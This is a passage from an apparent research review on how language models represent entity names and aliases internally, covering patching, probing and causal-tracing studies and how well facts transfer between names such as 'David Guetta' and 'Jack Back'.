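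In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) recorded the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in each early layer of Vicuna 13B, then inserted it into a prompt designed to elicit a description. With vectors from layers 1 to 3, the model described a country. With the layer 4 vector it described a royal title for queens, and with the layer 5 vector, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. With the layer 6 vector it described Diana herself. The last token had gradually taken in information from words further back in the name.

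Before this process is complete, there is little reason to expect similar representations for two names with different endings. For example, early layers produced descriptions of Great Britain and the Great Depression at the last word of "Alexander the Great".

### Adding facts about the entity

Kevin Meng and colleagues published an influential account of where models recall facts in 2022. Their method, causal tracing, adds random noise to the name in a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores one internal vector at a time to its normal value. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, give the measure, the indirect effect, as

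IE = P(answer | noise, one vector restored) − P(answer | noise)

Meng and colleagues found that the last token of the name was a critical position and that MLPs played a large part there.

Geva and colleagues then examined what the vector at this position contains in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured what share of them also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off the MLPs in ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

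The model still has to select the fact that completes the prompt. In "Beats Music is owned by", it has to extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music" when it processes the last token, "by". When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

Enrichment could give two names of one entity similar vectors even when their tokens are unrelated. For example, early MLPs could add "basketball" and "Spain" to the vectors for both "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés". However, the model might have learned these additions separately for each name. In that case, training on a new fact about Taugrés may also teach the model that fact about Saski Baskonia when it changes the layers that use the enriched vector, but not when it changes only the early additions for "Taugrés".

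The added material also goes beyond facts about the entity. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". The vectors of two Southeast Asian leaders could therefore have much in common.

#### What later studies changed

Choe and colleagues repeated these tests on 17 models. GPT and Llama models relied on early MLPs, as expected, but in Qwen and DeepSeek models, early attention at the last token of the name contributed more. The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is a version of Qwen, so these may be one exception rather than two. Their results also depended on the method. In the Qwen models, replacing attention outputs with their noisy versions had little effect, and attention's role became clear only when the researchers set the outputs to zero across five layers.

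This seems to conflict with the single MLP neurons that Yona and colleagues found for famous entities in Qwen2.5-7B, but both findings could be right if attention has to assemble the name before such a neuron can respond. Instruction tuning left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities. In OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA, though, a variant of a name led to the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts.

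The vector at the end of a name also varies with context. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied questions whose answers depend on the year. In four open-weight models, the year changed the vector at the name's last token, and attention then extracted the answer for that year from it. Information about the year also reached the end of the prompt directly, and the models used both routes for most questions.

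In later layers, facts about the entity become harder to extract from this vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to the model shifting towards predicting the next token, the same explanation Sakata and colleagues suggested for the decline in clustering.

### Getting a name back from one vector

Morand and colleagues tested how much of a name a single vector retains. They ran news sentences through Pythia and Phi models and recorded the vector at the last token of each name. They then fed this vector back into the same model, together with a *task vector* trained to make the model write out the name. They kept the model's parameters fixed and used one task vector per layer for all names.

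The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and vectors from middle layers worked best. In Phi-2, the last token's input vector, which the network has not yet processed, was enough for 33% of names, presumably because some names have only one token and others are easy to guess from their ending. Vectors from layer 20 of 32 were enough for 64%. When Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same texts, the best result was 9%, so the models evidently handle names differently from arbitrary strings.

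Longer names were harder to recover, but frequency mattered more than length. Names that appeared often in the Pile, the collection of text used to train Pythia, were much easier to recover. For less common names, the last token's vector usually didn't hold the whole name. The researchers could construct a vector that made the model write almost any name, so limited capacity doesn't explain why the rest was missing.

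When Phi-2 also had the original sentence, it could recover names unseen in training by copying them. It reproduced 93% of all names but only 19% of the random sequences, so copying a name takes more than counting back three tokens. The model can apparently tell where an unfamiliar name begins and ends, which doesn't require knowing who or what the name refers to.

#### The same name or another one?

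The 65% suggests that in many cases the vector still contains enough information to recover the particular name the model read. Morand and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the original string, so writing "New York City" after reading "NYC" was a failure. If the vector kept no information about the name, the model would be as likely to produce "David Guetta" as "Jack Back".

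In their random sample of 20 failures from Phi-2, "Rangoon" came back as "Yangon", the newer name of the same city, and "Major" as "John Major". Most of the rest were wrong, though often close. The football coach Roberto Mancini became Carlo Mazzone, another Italian coach, and the Chinese city of Wenchang became Changsha. In these cases, the vectors seem to have preserved the entity's type and country better than its identity.

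Morand and colleagues trained the task vectors to reproduce the original string, so the experiment can't show how much information the vectors contain about the entity's identity. A more informative version would train them to produce the canonical name from an alias and test them on entities left out of training.

Their *Entity Lens* comes closer to this. It applies the task vectors to the vector of every token at every layer, to show which entity that token's vector suggests. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the vector at "Lights" gave "City of Lights" in layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" in layer 11 and "Paris" in layer 26. In the last layer, the vector at "landmark" gave "Eiffel Tower". Here the model gets from one name to another. But this is a single example, and texts often put this nickname right next to "Paris", so the model may have learned the two together as a phrase.

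Another example is weaker. In a sentence about the mathematicians Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot, the lens correctly gave "Mandelbrot" at "latter", but it also gave that name at many other words, including "the".

Another result suggests that information about a name's spelling is partly separate from information about the entity. Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens made the name easier to reproduce, but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country with a simple linear mapping. That mapping had worked for 74% of landmarks when it used the last token's vector. Two names could therefore be similar in the part of the vector that matters for facts and still differ in the part that preserves spelling.

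### Can a description lead to the same place?

A text can also refer to something without naming it. If it describes an instrument that doctors use to listen to the heart but never uses the word "stethoscope", the model's vectors might still come to resemble those for that word.

In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested this with 200 nouns for everyday kinds of object, so the results don't directly concern particular people or places. The models were Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. AI agents wrote a description and a paraphrase for each noun, and a check found that none contained the noun. Dictionary definitions, available for 177 of the nouns, gave similar results.

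Each prompt gave a description followed by "This object is called". Cárdenas Piepereit compared the vector at "called" with vectors for the correct noun and ten other nouns of similar familiarity and length. The noun vectors were recorded in prompts without a description. The score is 1 if the correct noun is closest, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Guessing would give an average of 0.27.

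A patching test then inserted the vector at "called" into a prompt with no real description and measured how much the noun's log-probability changed. The strictest control used a vector from the description of a closely related object instead. The table shows the advantage over this control in nats. An advantage of 0.7 nats doubles the probability.

| | Similarity, halfway through | Similarity, three quarters through | Patch advantage, halfway | Patch advantage, three quarters |
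|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.36 | 0.68 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.42 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 4.28 |

Halfway through the network, the vectors were somewhat closer to the right noun than expected by chance, but patching one in worked no better than patching in one from a related object's description. Three quarters of the way through, patching clearly favored the right noun. Copying the vectors of the whole description had large effects halfway through, but as Cárdenas Piepereit notes, this is nearly the same as copying the description itself.

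Removing the directions most closely tied to the noun's tokens barely changed the best similarity scores. Phi-3-mini's, for example, fell from 0.91 to 0.89. This suggests that the vector at "called" doesn't resemble the noun only because the model is about to write it. But a Patchscopes test on the same vectors stayed near chance, with best scores between 0.29 and 0.35. The evidence that a description leads to a name-like vector therefore depends on the measure, and it comes from three small models.

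Models identify familiar names in early layers, whereas these descriptions pointed to a specific noun much later. This delay matters for relating texts because a model may identify the thing too late for the layers that would add facts about it. An experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues supports this. They asked Vicuna 13B questions such as who the current CEO of "the company that created Visual Basic" is, using 46 for which the model could produce both facts separately. It answered 20% correctly. When they processed the description separately and inserted its final vector into the rest of the question, accuracy rose to 50%. That figure is optimistic because they counted a question as correct if any combination of layers worked.

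### Common, rare and newly coined names

If early layers learn to recognize a name and add information about its entity, how much they add should depend on how common the name is, as well as how famous the entity is. "David Guetta" may have appeared often enough in training for the model to add "DJ" and "Paris" within a few layers. "Jack Back" is rarer, and its tokens usually mean something else, so the model may add much less, even though both names refer to the same famous man.

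Results for rare entities fit this. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had Vicuna describe entities from their vectors, and its descriptions of the 200 least popular entities in a collection of questions matched Wikipedia much less closely than its descriptions of the 200 most popular. But the two groups contained different entities, so a direct test would compare common and rare names of the same entity.

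The extreme case is a newly coined alias. Suppose some documents call Guetta "Velmora Tash". Before training on these documents, no layer has learned anything about the name to add, so its vector can reflect only its tokens and the surrounding text. If a prompt states that Tash is Guetta, attention can bring information about him to later mentions of Tash, but only within that prompt. Training on many texts about Tash could teach the model to add "DJ" and "club music", but these also fit Martin Solveig. To bring the name's vector closer to Guetta's than to other DJs', the model would need to learn something from those texts that distinguishes him from them, or use a statement that Tash and Guetta are the same man.

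## Could the names cluster without the model treating them as one entity?

Names can cluster because the texts around them share a vocabulary, as texts about Jack Back, David Guetta and Martin Solveig do. The test sentences, or the way researchers processed the vectors, could also produce clusters. Premise 2, that names cluster because they name one entity, holds only if these explanations fail to account for the clusters. Even then, premise 3, that the model uses the shared representation, could be false.

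### Names that appear near the same words

Earlier studies trained simple decoders to predict facts from language models' internal vectors, and took the decoders' success as evidence that the models represent the world or inner states such as pain. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran four of these analyses with static word vectors, such as FastText's, to measure how much word associations alone can predict. An algorithm computes static vectors from how often words occur near each other in a large collection of text.

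Two of the analyses used 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. The average of the static vectors for the words in a name predicted a place's coordinates with an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) of 0.50 to 0.59, and a person's year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. In the third analysis, static vectors ranked a sentence about pain above a closely matched control 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% for 25 language models. The fourth used stories that convey one of twelve emotions without naming it. Static vectors picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. The stories came from a replication because the original researchers hadn't released theirs.

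Language models still did better on places and dates. To find out why, Barenholtz added static vectors for each Wikipedia article. The algorithm learns an article's vector partly from the words around links to it, so human editors supply the identities, as they did for RELIC. The table covers places and people that have such a vector.

| | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
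|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Static vector of the entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Much of the language models' advantage disappears when someone supplies the right entity. The models received only the name, so they must have worked out much about the entity themselves. This mildly supports premise 2.

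But a decoder can do well here with very coarse information. Guessing that every place is at the average coordinates of its country's places gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's vectors that a linear map could predict from the country, R² dropped to 0.01 or less. Guetta and Solveig are both French, so a decoder could do well on a test like this even if the vectors didn't distinguish them. However, the removed part was only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the vectors for places, so the rest could still hold finer information.

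Telling entities apart requires that finer information, and static vectors are much worse at it. In the test by Sakata and colleagues, the static FastText vectors performed far below the larger language models on entities with varied names. But entity identity may not explain the whole gap, because FastText received only the name, while the language models also received the sentence containing it. A fairer baseline would average the static vectors of every word in the sentence.

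Sakata and colleagues' data include some very similar entities, such as Tesla and Nissan. A model that often confused them couldn't have reached an overall F1 of 0.9, so shared associations are a poor explanation for the clustering of common names. They remain a good explanation for names like "Taugrés", which clustered poorly. It would help to know whether "Taugrés" lies closer to "Saski Baskonia" than to the name of another Spanish basketball club.

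Models also confuse similar entities in what they write. *ALCUNA* (2023) tested models on artificial entities, each derived from a real one. Nearly all the models were worse at telling the two apart when they shared more properties. A name that differed from the real one by a single character also caused more errors than a random string did, even when the properties were the same.

### The sentence may identify the entity

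Only a few clubs could fill the blank in "___ signed a guard from Real Madrid before the Spanish league season began." In Sakata and colleagues' test, the model had already processed the whole sentence, so a name's vector could reflect all such clues. A model should use these clues for ambiguous names, since only the sentence can show which Georgia the writer means. With aliases, the clues create a problem, since the vectors for "Taugrés" and "Saski Baskonia" could be similar because Wikipedia describes the same team around both names, even if the model has never connected the two names.

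Researchers can remove these clues by presenting the name alone, as Barenholtz did. In Llama-2, R² for predicting coordinates rose from about 0.5 before the first layer to 0.88 in layer 24. The model evidently retrieves information about an entity from its name, so the sentence can't be the only source. But Barenholtz used one name per entity, so his results don't show whether two names retrieve the same information.

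Swapping names between contexts would separate the influence of the name from that of the sentence. Researchers could put "Jack Back" into a sentence written about Solveig, and "Martin Solveig" into one written about Guetta. If the vector for "Jack Back" moves to Solveig's cluster, the sentence determines its position, and if it stays in Guetta's cluster, the name does. Neither Sakata and colleagues nor Barenholtz ran this test.

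In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) used sentences that gave no information about people beyond their names, with similar people as controls. They asked models questions such as "Do [a] and [b] refer to the same person?" about 601 people in Wikidata, a public database. Each true pair consisted of a person's canonical name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Each false pair named two different people, nearly always with the same occupation and usually from the same country. One false pair was Lady Gaga and Reese Witherspoon.

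When the question was in English and both names were in Latin letters, Qwen2.5-7B rejected 99.6% of the false pairs, so it rarely mistook two people with similar careers for one person. But it accepted only 56.3% of the true pairs, missing many real aliases. The smaller Gemma-2-2b accepted 98% of the true pairs, but also more than half of the false ones.

A person's names often resemble each other, so a model could match them fairly well by comparing spelling. Gopal and colleagues tested this by comparing a probe on Qwen's internal vectors with a simple classifier that used five features of the strings, such as how many characters they share. They trained both on names in Latin letters and tested them on names in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. With questions in Marathi, the string classifier was right 93.3% of the time and the probe 92.5%, with true and false pairs weighted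 equally.

They then rebuilt the false pairs so that the names were about as similar as in the true pairs, though they could closely match only 25 of the 120 test pairs. The string classifier fell to 79.6%, while the probe stayed at 90.8%. Qwen's vectors therefore contain information about the match that these five features miss. That information could be knowledge of the person, but it could also be subtler spelling patterns or the familiarity of a name.

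This experiment also can't show that the two names have similar vectors in separate texts. Both names were in the same question, so the model could compare them directly through attention.

### Directions chosen with the labels

Sakata and colleagues used the entity labels to choose the 20 dimensions of their discriminant analysis. If researchers then score the separation on the same data, some of it may be an artifact of that choice. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping".

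Using test labels to choose features can greatly inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports a simulation with 160 samples of pure noise, each with 20,000 features, split into two meaningless classes. When the researchers used all the labels to choose features, a classifier reached 91% accuracy on its test set. When they used only the training samples, it reached 45% to 56%, about chance.

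Sakata and colleagues describe a held-out test set for their linear probes, but none for the cluster scores. Their random baseline's score of 0.01 doesn't show how much the fitted reduction could add to the cluster scores, because they generated the baseline's vectors directly in 20 dimensions, without the reduction.

A rough calculation suggests that it adds little. The simulation had 125 features for every sample, whereas Sakata and colleagues had about 40 mentions for every dimension of Llama-2 7B's vectors. For pure noise, random matrix theory gives the approximate separation in the best direction that the method can find:

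R = ((1 + √(a + b − ab)) / (1 − b))²

R is the variance between entities relative to the variance within them, scaled so that a random direction has R = 1. Here a is the number of dimensions divided by one less than the number of entities (4,096 / 7,876 ≈ 0.52), and b is the number of dimensions divided by the difference between the number of mentions and the number of entities (4,096 / 156,639 ≈ 0.03). These values give R ≈ 3.2, so 20 directions chosen from noise would separate entities about as well as 60 random ones. Sakata and colleagues' random vectors score only 0.05 in 60 dimensions, far below the 0.9 of the real vectors.

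So fitted noise can't explain the clusters, though the fitting may still have raised the scores somewhat. The rare aliases are a greater concern, because the method chose its directions using labels that group "Taugrés" with "Saski Baskonia". A stricter test would leave out every mention of "Taugrés" when choosing the directions and calculating the team's centroid, then check whether those mentions are closer to that centroid than to any other. The probes' test set doesn't do this, because the data was split by mention, not by name, so the same name could appear in both the training and test sets.

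### Information that the model doesn't use

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a clear case of a model using a piece of information for some questions but not others. They trained probes on the vectors Qwen3-32B produced while processing descriptions of eight characters. From the vectors for sentences about one character, the probes could identify both that character's main trait and the previous character's. The model encoded the two traits in largely separate directions.

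They then used short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." to test how the model uses the information about Alice present at Bob's words. Patching the vectors there changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?" Adding a direction for the previous character's trait could also make the model more likely to answer that two neighbors had opposite traits. But patching at Bob's words had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, or what the tall character was called. For those questions the model relied on Alice's own words, even though a probe could find the answer at Bob's.

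Something similar could happen with aliases. The vector at "Jack Back" might contain enough information to identify Guetta, and the model might use that information to predict the title of a remix but not to answer a question about his birthplace. Evidence that the model uses the information for one task doesn't show that it does so for others.

Probes can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but patching those vectors did not change the answer. In middle layers, patching did change the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. The weaker clustering of names in later layers therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped using entity identity there.

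A wrong answer doesn't prove that information went unused, either. With Marathi questions and Devanagari names, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only about 6% of the true pairs in Gopal and colleagues' test set, while a probe at the second name identified 88% of them. Most of the information had reached the output, but the model was biased toward "no". When Gopal and colleagues added the same constant to its score for "yes" over "no" for every pair, it identified 81% of the true pairs, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

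#### Patching one form of a name over another

Gopal and colleagues also tested where in the question the information has its effect. They took questions that Qwen got wrong when the names were in Devanagari but right when at least one was in Latin letters, and copied vectors from the successful run into the failed one. Copying them at the second name raised the score for "yes" over "no" by 2.7 to 3.2 points, depending on the language of the question, while copying them at the first name raised it by at most 0.3. When they swapped the order of the names, the effect stayed at the second position, which is the first place where attention can reach both names.

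This is evidence that the model uses the vector at the second name, but it doesn't show that the vector matters because it identifies a particular person. The control was to patch in a vector from a question about someone else. The right person's vector worked better by 2.1 points in Marathi, but there was no reliable difference in Hindi or English. The useful information may have been closer to "these names match" than to "this is Lady Gaga". Each language had only 12 to 24 questions.

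Another experiment distinguishes more clearly between information a probe can read and information the model uses to answer. Gopal and colleagues copied only a vector's component along a single direction, instead of the whole vector. Copying along the direction that a probe used to recognize true pairs had almost no effect on the answer. Copying along a different direction, chosen for its influence on the output, had about half the effect of copying the whole vector. The probe's direction could still matter in some other way.

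### Who compares the vectors?

Suppose two witnesses who have never met each draw a man they saw. A detective compares the drawings and notices that they show the same face. The drawings were already alike, but neither witness knew that, and nobody would have found out without comparing them.

A researcher can find that vectors from separate runs are similar even though the model never compares them. The model computes one vector at "Guetta" while processing the biography, and another at "Back" while processing the chart report. The first vector no longer exists during the second run. The researcher's program might compute a cosine of 0.8 between them, but no step in either run takes both vectors as input. Similarly, two of the mental files that Cappelen and Dever describe could list nearly the same properties without the thinker ever linking them.

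When both names are in one prompt, the model can make a comparison of its own. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens it considers:

score = (Qx) · (Kx′)

Here x is the vector at the later token, x′ is the vector at the earlier one, and Q and K are learned matrices. The score determines how much information moves from the earlier token to the later one. It can be low even when the cosine between x and x′ is high, because Q and K may discard the features that make the two vectors similar.

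When a model processes texts in separate runs, the similarity between its vectors for two names can affect its answers even though it never compares them. If a later layer responds to what the vectors for "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" have in common by adding "Paris", it will do so in both runs. The similarity then helps produce the model's answer, and the two names are linked through the parameters that respond to both.

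To test for such a link, researchers could change only the common part. Gopal and colleagues' method for copying selected directions would work here too:

h′ = h + UUᵀ(s − h)

In this version, h is the vector at one of Guetta's names, s is the vector at "Martin Solveig", and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that Guetta's names share and that distinguish him from other DJs. The formula replaces h's component in those directions with Solveig's and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model uses the shared part to retrieve facts, it should answer questions about both "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" with facts about Solveig. The model should still be able to reproduce the original name, because the part specific to that name hasn't changed. If only the answers about "David Guetta" change, the model must be retrieving facts about Jack Back in some other way.

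This test needs facts that the model gets right under both names. Guetta's occupation wouldn't work for the model in Nishida and colleagues' example, which misidentified Jack Back as an actor.

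## Is a fact known under one name available under another?

A fact known under one name is usually available under another, though much depends on how different the names are. Nishida and colleagues, who found the Jack Back example, asked 13 language models thousands of factual questions, using different names for the same entity. The models were fairly consistent when the names differed by an accent or a period, and less so when one was a pseudonym or an abbreviation. The dataset, RedirectQA, tests only the models' answers, so it can't show whether facts transfer because the names have similar vectors.

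### Names from Wikipedia redirects

Wikipedia has a page called "NYT" that only forwards readers to the article "The New York Times". Wikipedia calls such a page a redirect, and editors often add a category that explains it, in this case "Redirects from initialisms". Redirects therefore give researchers a large supply of aliases, many already sorted by how they relate to the canonical name.

Some redirects aren't aliases, though. The title of a book may lead to the article about its author. Nishida and colleagues selected 33 common categories by hand in which the redirect really names the subject of the article, and grouped them into three classes:

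- *Other names and abbreviations* (8,667 cases) include birth names, pseudonyms, surnames and initialisms, such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder.
- *Spelling variants* (4,928 cases) differ in accents, punctuation, capital letters and the like, such as "Nicolas Sarközy" for "Nicolas Sarkozy".
- *Typical errors* (2,884 cases) are common mistakes, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for "Cristiano Ronaldo".

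Some aliases belong to more than one class.

The facts come from Wikidata and have the form (subject, relation, object), for example (Pelé, occupation, footballer). They cover 16 relations, including occupation, sport and place of birth. For each fact, the subject's name changes between questions but the right answer stays the same. The researchers removed any alias that was also the English label of an entity in Wikidata, because a question using it could be ambiguous. This left 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of a canonical name and an alias. The researchers worded every question in two ways.

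Ten of the 13 models have public training data: four sizes of Pythia, two of OpenSciRef and four of OLMo 2, ranging from 410 million to 32 billion parameters. The other three are Qwen 3 30B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt started with 15 solved examples about other relations, all using canonical names. An answer counted as right if its first line contained any accepted name of the correct answer.

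These four pairs show what can happen, with answers from Pythia-12B:

| Question | Canonical name | Alias |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation? | David Guetta: DJ (right) | Jack Back: actor (wrong) |
| Sport? | José García Castro: baseball (wrong) | Pepillo II: soccer (right) |
| City of birth? | J. M. Coetzee: Cape Town (right) | J M Coetzee: Cape Town (right) |
| Occupation? | Stan Coveleski: baseball player (right) | Stan Covaleski: actor (wrong) |

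The model answers correctly when given the player's alias, "Pepillo II", but not his canonical name, "José García Castro". Wikipedia's editors choose titles that people will recognize, but the model may have learned the fact from texts that use another name. Perhaps match reports called him Pepillo. The model may also have guessed, since "Pepillo II" sounds like a soccer player's nickname and "José García Castro" gives no hint of his profession. One pair of names isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

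### How often the answer changes with the name

Nishida and colleagues call a pair consistent if the model is right under both names or wrong under both. Because a model can be consistently wrong, they report separately on the pairs where it was right under the canonical name. Sakata and colleagues don't separate out these pairs in their figures of 71% and 39% for organizations.

Across the 13 models, results were most consistent for spelling variants and least consistent for other names and abbreviations, with typical errors generally in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult, while long versions of a name tended to work better, possibly because they contain more clues. The second wording of the questions produced much the same pattern.

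The group had published exact counts for Pythia-12B a year earlier, in *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2025). They used a smaller, early version of the dataset and required exact matches with the accepted answers. The last two columns give the share of aliases for which the model was right:

| | Pairs | If right under the canonical name | If wrong under the canonical name |
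|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 7,104 | 84.2% | 5.8% |
| Typical errors | 705 | 71.3% | 4.0% |
| Other names and abbreviations | 4,731 | 68.6% | 5.9% |
| All | 12,468 | 79.8% | 5.8% |

More than half of these pairs are spelling variants, so the overall figure of 79.8% is weak evidence about names like "Jack Back". For other names and abbreviations, the model failed on nearly a third of the facts it had given correctly under the canonical name. For example, it correctly gave the writer Theodore Hook's birthplace as London under his own name, but gave New York under his pen name, Alfred Allendale.

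Average accuracy almost completely hides this. In the same class, Pythia-12B answered 24% of the questions correctly with canonical names and 21% with aliases, but it lost 351 correct answers and gained 215 others when aliases replaced the canonical names.

Some of the losses probably have little to do with connecting names. When a model's answer is uncertain, almost any change to the prompt can change it, and the model loses 15.8% of its correct answers even when the alias is only a spelling variant. If general instability causes the same loss when the alias is a different name, it explains about half of the 31.4% loss for those aliases. This is only a rough estimate, because the two classes of alias contain different entities.

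Other pairs make transfer look better than it is. One question in the early version is "In what country is 1995-96 Cupa României?", where the alias differs from the canonical name only in having a hyphen instead of a dash. A model can infer "Romania" from either name without knowing anything about that season's competition. A model can also get both answers right by guessing, such as by naming a common occupation. A fairer estimate would subtract the questions that a model also gets right for an invented name of the same kind.

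In a separate preliminary experiment, Nishida and colleagues added aliases to PopQA, an older set of questions about entities. Pythia-12B answered correctly under only one of the two names in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. Of the 7,106 pairs it answered correctly under the canonical name, it also answered 4,285 (60%) correctly under the alias. That is well below the 79.8% above, perhaps because the mix of aliases was different.

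#### Larger and newer models

Larger models were more consistent in several of the model families, but not in every family or for every kind of alias. The answers of Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini also depended on the name. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones probably fail to recall fewer facts when the name changes.

There is some evidence that facts a model knows under a person's name are also available under a misspelling of it. *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026), which tested how far models rely on memory when they label texts about public figures, reports that all three models it evaluated recognized nearly all of the figures and reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the intended person. But these people are well known and a misspelled name still looks like the original, so an obscure pseudonym is a much harder case.

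### Do texts that use other names help?

A model that answers correctly under an alias may have learned the fact from texts that use the alias. Nishida and colleagues therefore looked for signs of transfer between names by examining how often names occur in the training data.

Suppose two musicians each have a pseudonym that occurs 50 times in a model's training data. The data mentions one musician 10,000 times and the other 100 times, counting all their names. If the model learns about each name separately, it should answer questions that use either pseudonym equally well. If it can also use facts it learned under a musician's other names, it should do better on the pseudonym of the musician mentioned more often.

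To test this, the researchers used DBpedia Spotlight, a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles, to get two counts for every name in a question. *Entity frequency* is how often the training data mentions the entity under any name, and *surface frequency* is how often it mentions the entity with that exact string. For Pythia, they used the Pile, which has about 300 billion tokens. They excluded names for which either count was zero, which left 4,284 cases of canonical names and aliases, covering 2,112 facts.

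In Pythia-12B, accuracy on aliases correlated at 0.196 with log entity frequency and at 0.146 with log surface frequency. These correlations alone are not enough to tell which frequency matters, because an entity that many texts mention will usually have more mentions under each of its names. Entity frequency could therefore predict accuracy even if only surface frequency mattered.

A *partial correlation* deals with this overlap. It measures how strongly X and Y are related after removing from both whatever a straight-line relationship with a third variable, Z, can predict:

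ρ(X, Y | Z) = (ρ_XY − ρ_XZ ρ_YZ) / √((1 − ρ_XZ²)(1 − ρ_YZ²))

Here X is log entity frequency, Y is accuracy and Z is log surface frequency. The published values imply a correlation of about 0.47 between the two frequencies for aliases. The partial correlation for entity frequency is then (0.196 − 0.47 × 0.146) / √((1 − 0.47²)(1 − 0.146²)), or about 0.146. It matches the simple correlation for surface frequency by coincidence. Swapping the two frequencies gives a partial correlation of 0.064 for surface frequency.

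So among aliases that are equally common in the training data, Pythia-12B does better on those whose entities have more mentions overall. If the model had learned each name separately, the 0.146 should have been close to zero. The 0.064 is evidence against the opposite view, that every name gives equal access to everything the model knows about the entity. The researchers conclude that what a model remembers depends partly, but not entirely, on the name used.

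For canonical names, the partial correlations are 0.148 for entity frequency and −0.009 for surface frequency. The frequency of the canonical name seems to have no effect of its own, but the effects of the two frequencies are hard to separate. That name often accounts for most of an entity's mentions, and the two frequencies have an implied correlation of about 0.83. Aliases are therefore a better test of whether a name's own frequency matters.

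#### Why the effect is small

A partial correlation of 0.146 means that entity frequency accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy that remains after controlling for surface frequency. That figure doesn't measure how much of what a model learns carries over from one name to another. Accuracy here is the average of two questions, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and much of its variation comes from other sources, such as some relations being easier than others and some answers being easy to guess. The number of texts that mention an entity is also a poor guide to how many state the particular fact, since a thousand chart reports about Guetta may never mention where he was born.

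The result also varies between models. These are the partial correlations for aliases in the smallest and largest members of two families:

| | Entity frequency | Surface frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.065 | 0.114 |

Entity frequency matters more in larger Pythia models but less in larger OLMo 2 models, and in the largest, OLMo 2 32B, surface frequency is the better predictor. If larger models were better at pooling what they learn under different names, that would explain the trend in Pythia but not the one in OLMo 2. OLMo 2 32B may already know most of the facts about frequently mentioned entities, in which case more mentions would make little difference. The counts for OLMo 2 are also less precise, because they come from a 10% sample of its training documents.

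#### Other explanations

Entity frequency could predict accuracy even if the model never connected an entity's names. Frequently mentioned entities may have more predictable facts, such as being a politician or from the United States. The model would then do better on them under any name.

Counting errors could have a similar effect. If Spotlight misses many mentions of "Jack Back", controlling for its count removes only part of the effect of the name's true frequency, and the rest may appear as an effect of entity frequency. To check whether the result depended on very rare aliases, Nishida and colleagues repeated the analysis with aliases that had more than 10 counted mentions. For Pythia-12B, the partial correlation for entity frequency rose to 0.165, while the one for surface frequency fell to 0.053 and was no longer statistically significant. If counts are more reliable for common aliases,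 this makes counting errors a less likely explanation.

Training on "Howard Graham Buffett" also changes how a model responds to "Howard G. Buffett", since the two names share most of their tokens. This is real transfer between names, but it requires only overlapping strings. Repeating the analysis with pseudonyms and other aliases that share no words with the canonical name would test whether transfer also occurs without that overlap.

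Finally, when more texts mention an entity, more of them are likely to contain two of its names. Frequencies can't separate the effect of these texts from transfer between texts that have no name in common.

### Asking directly whether two names match

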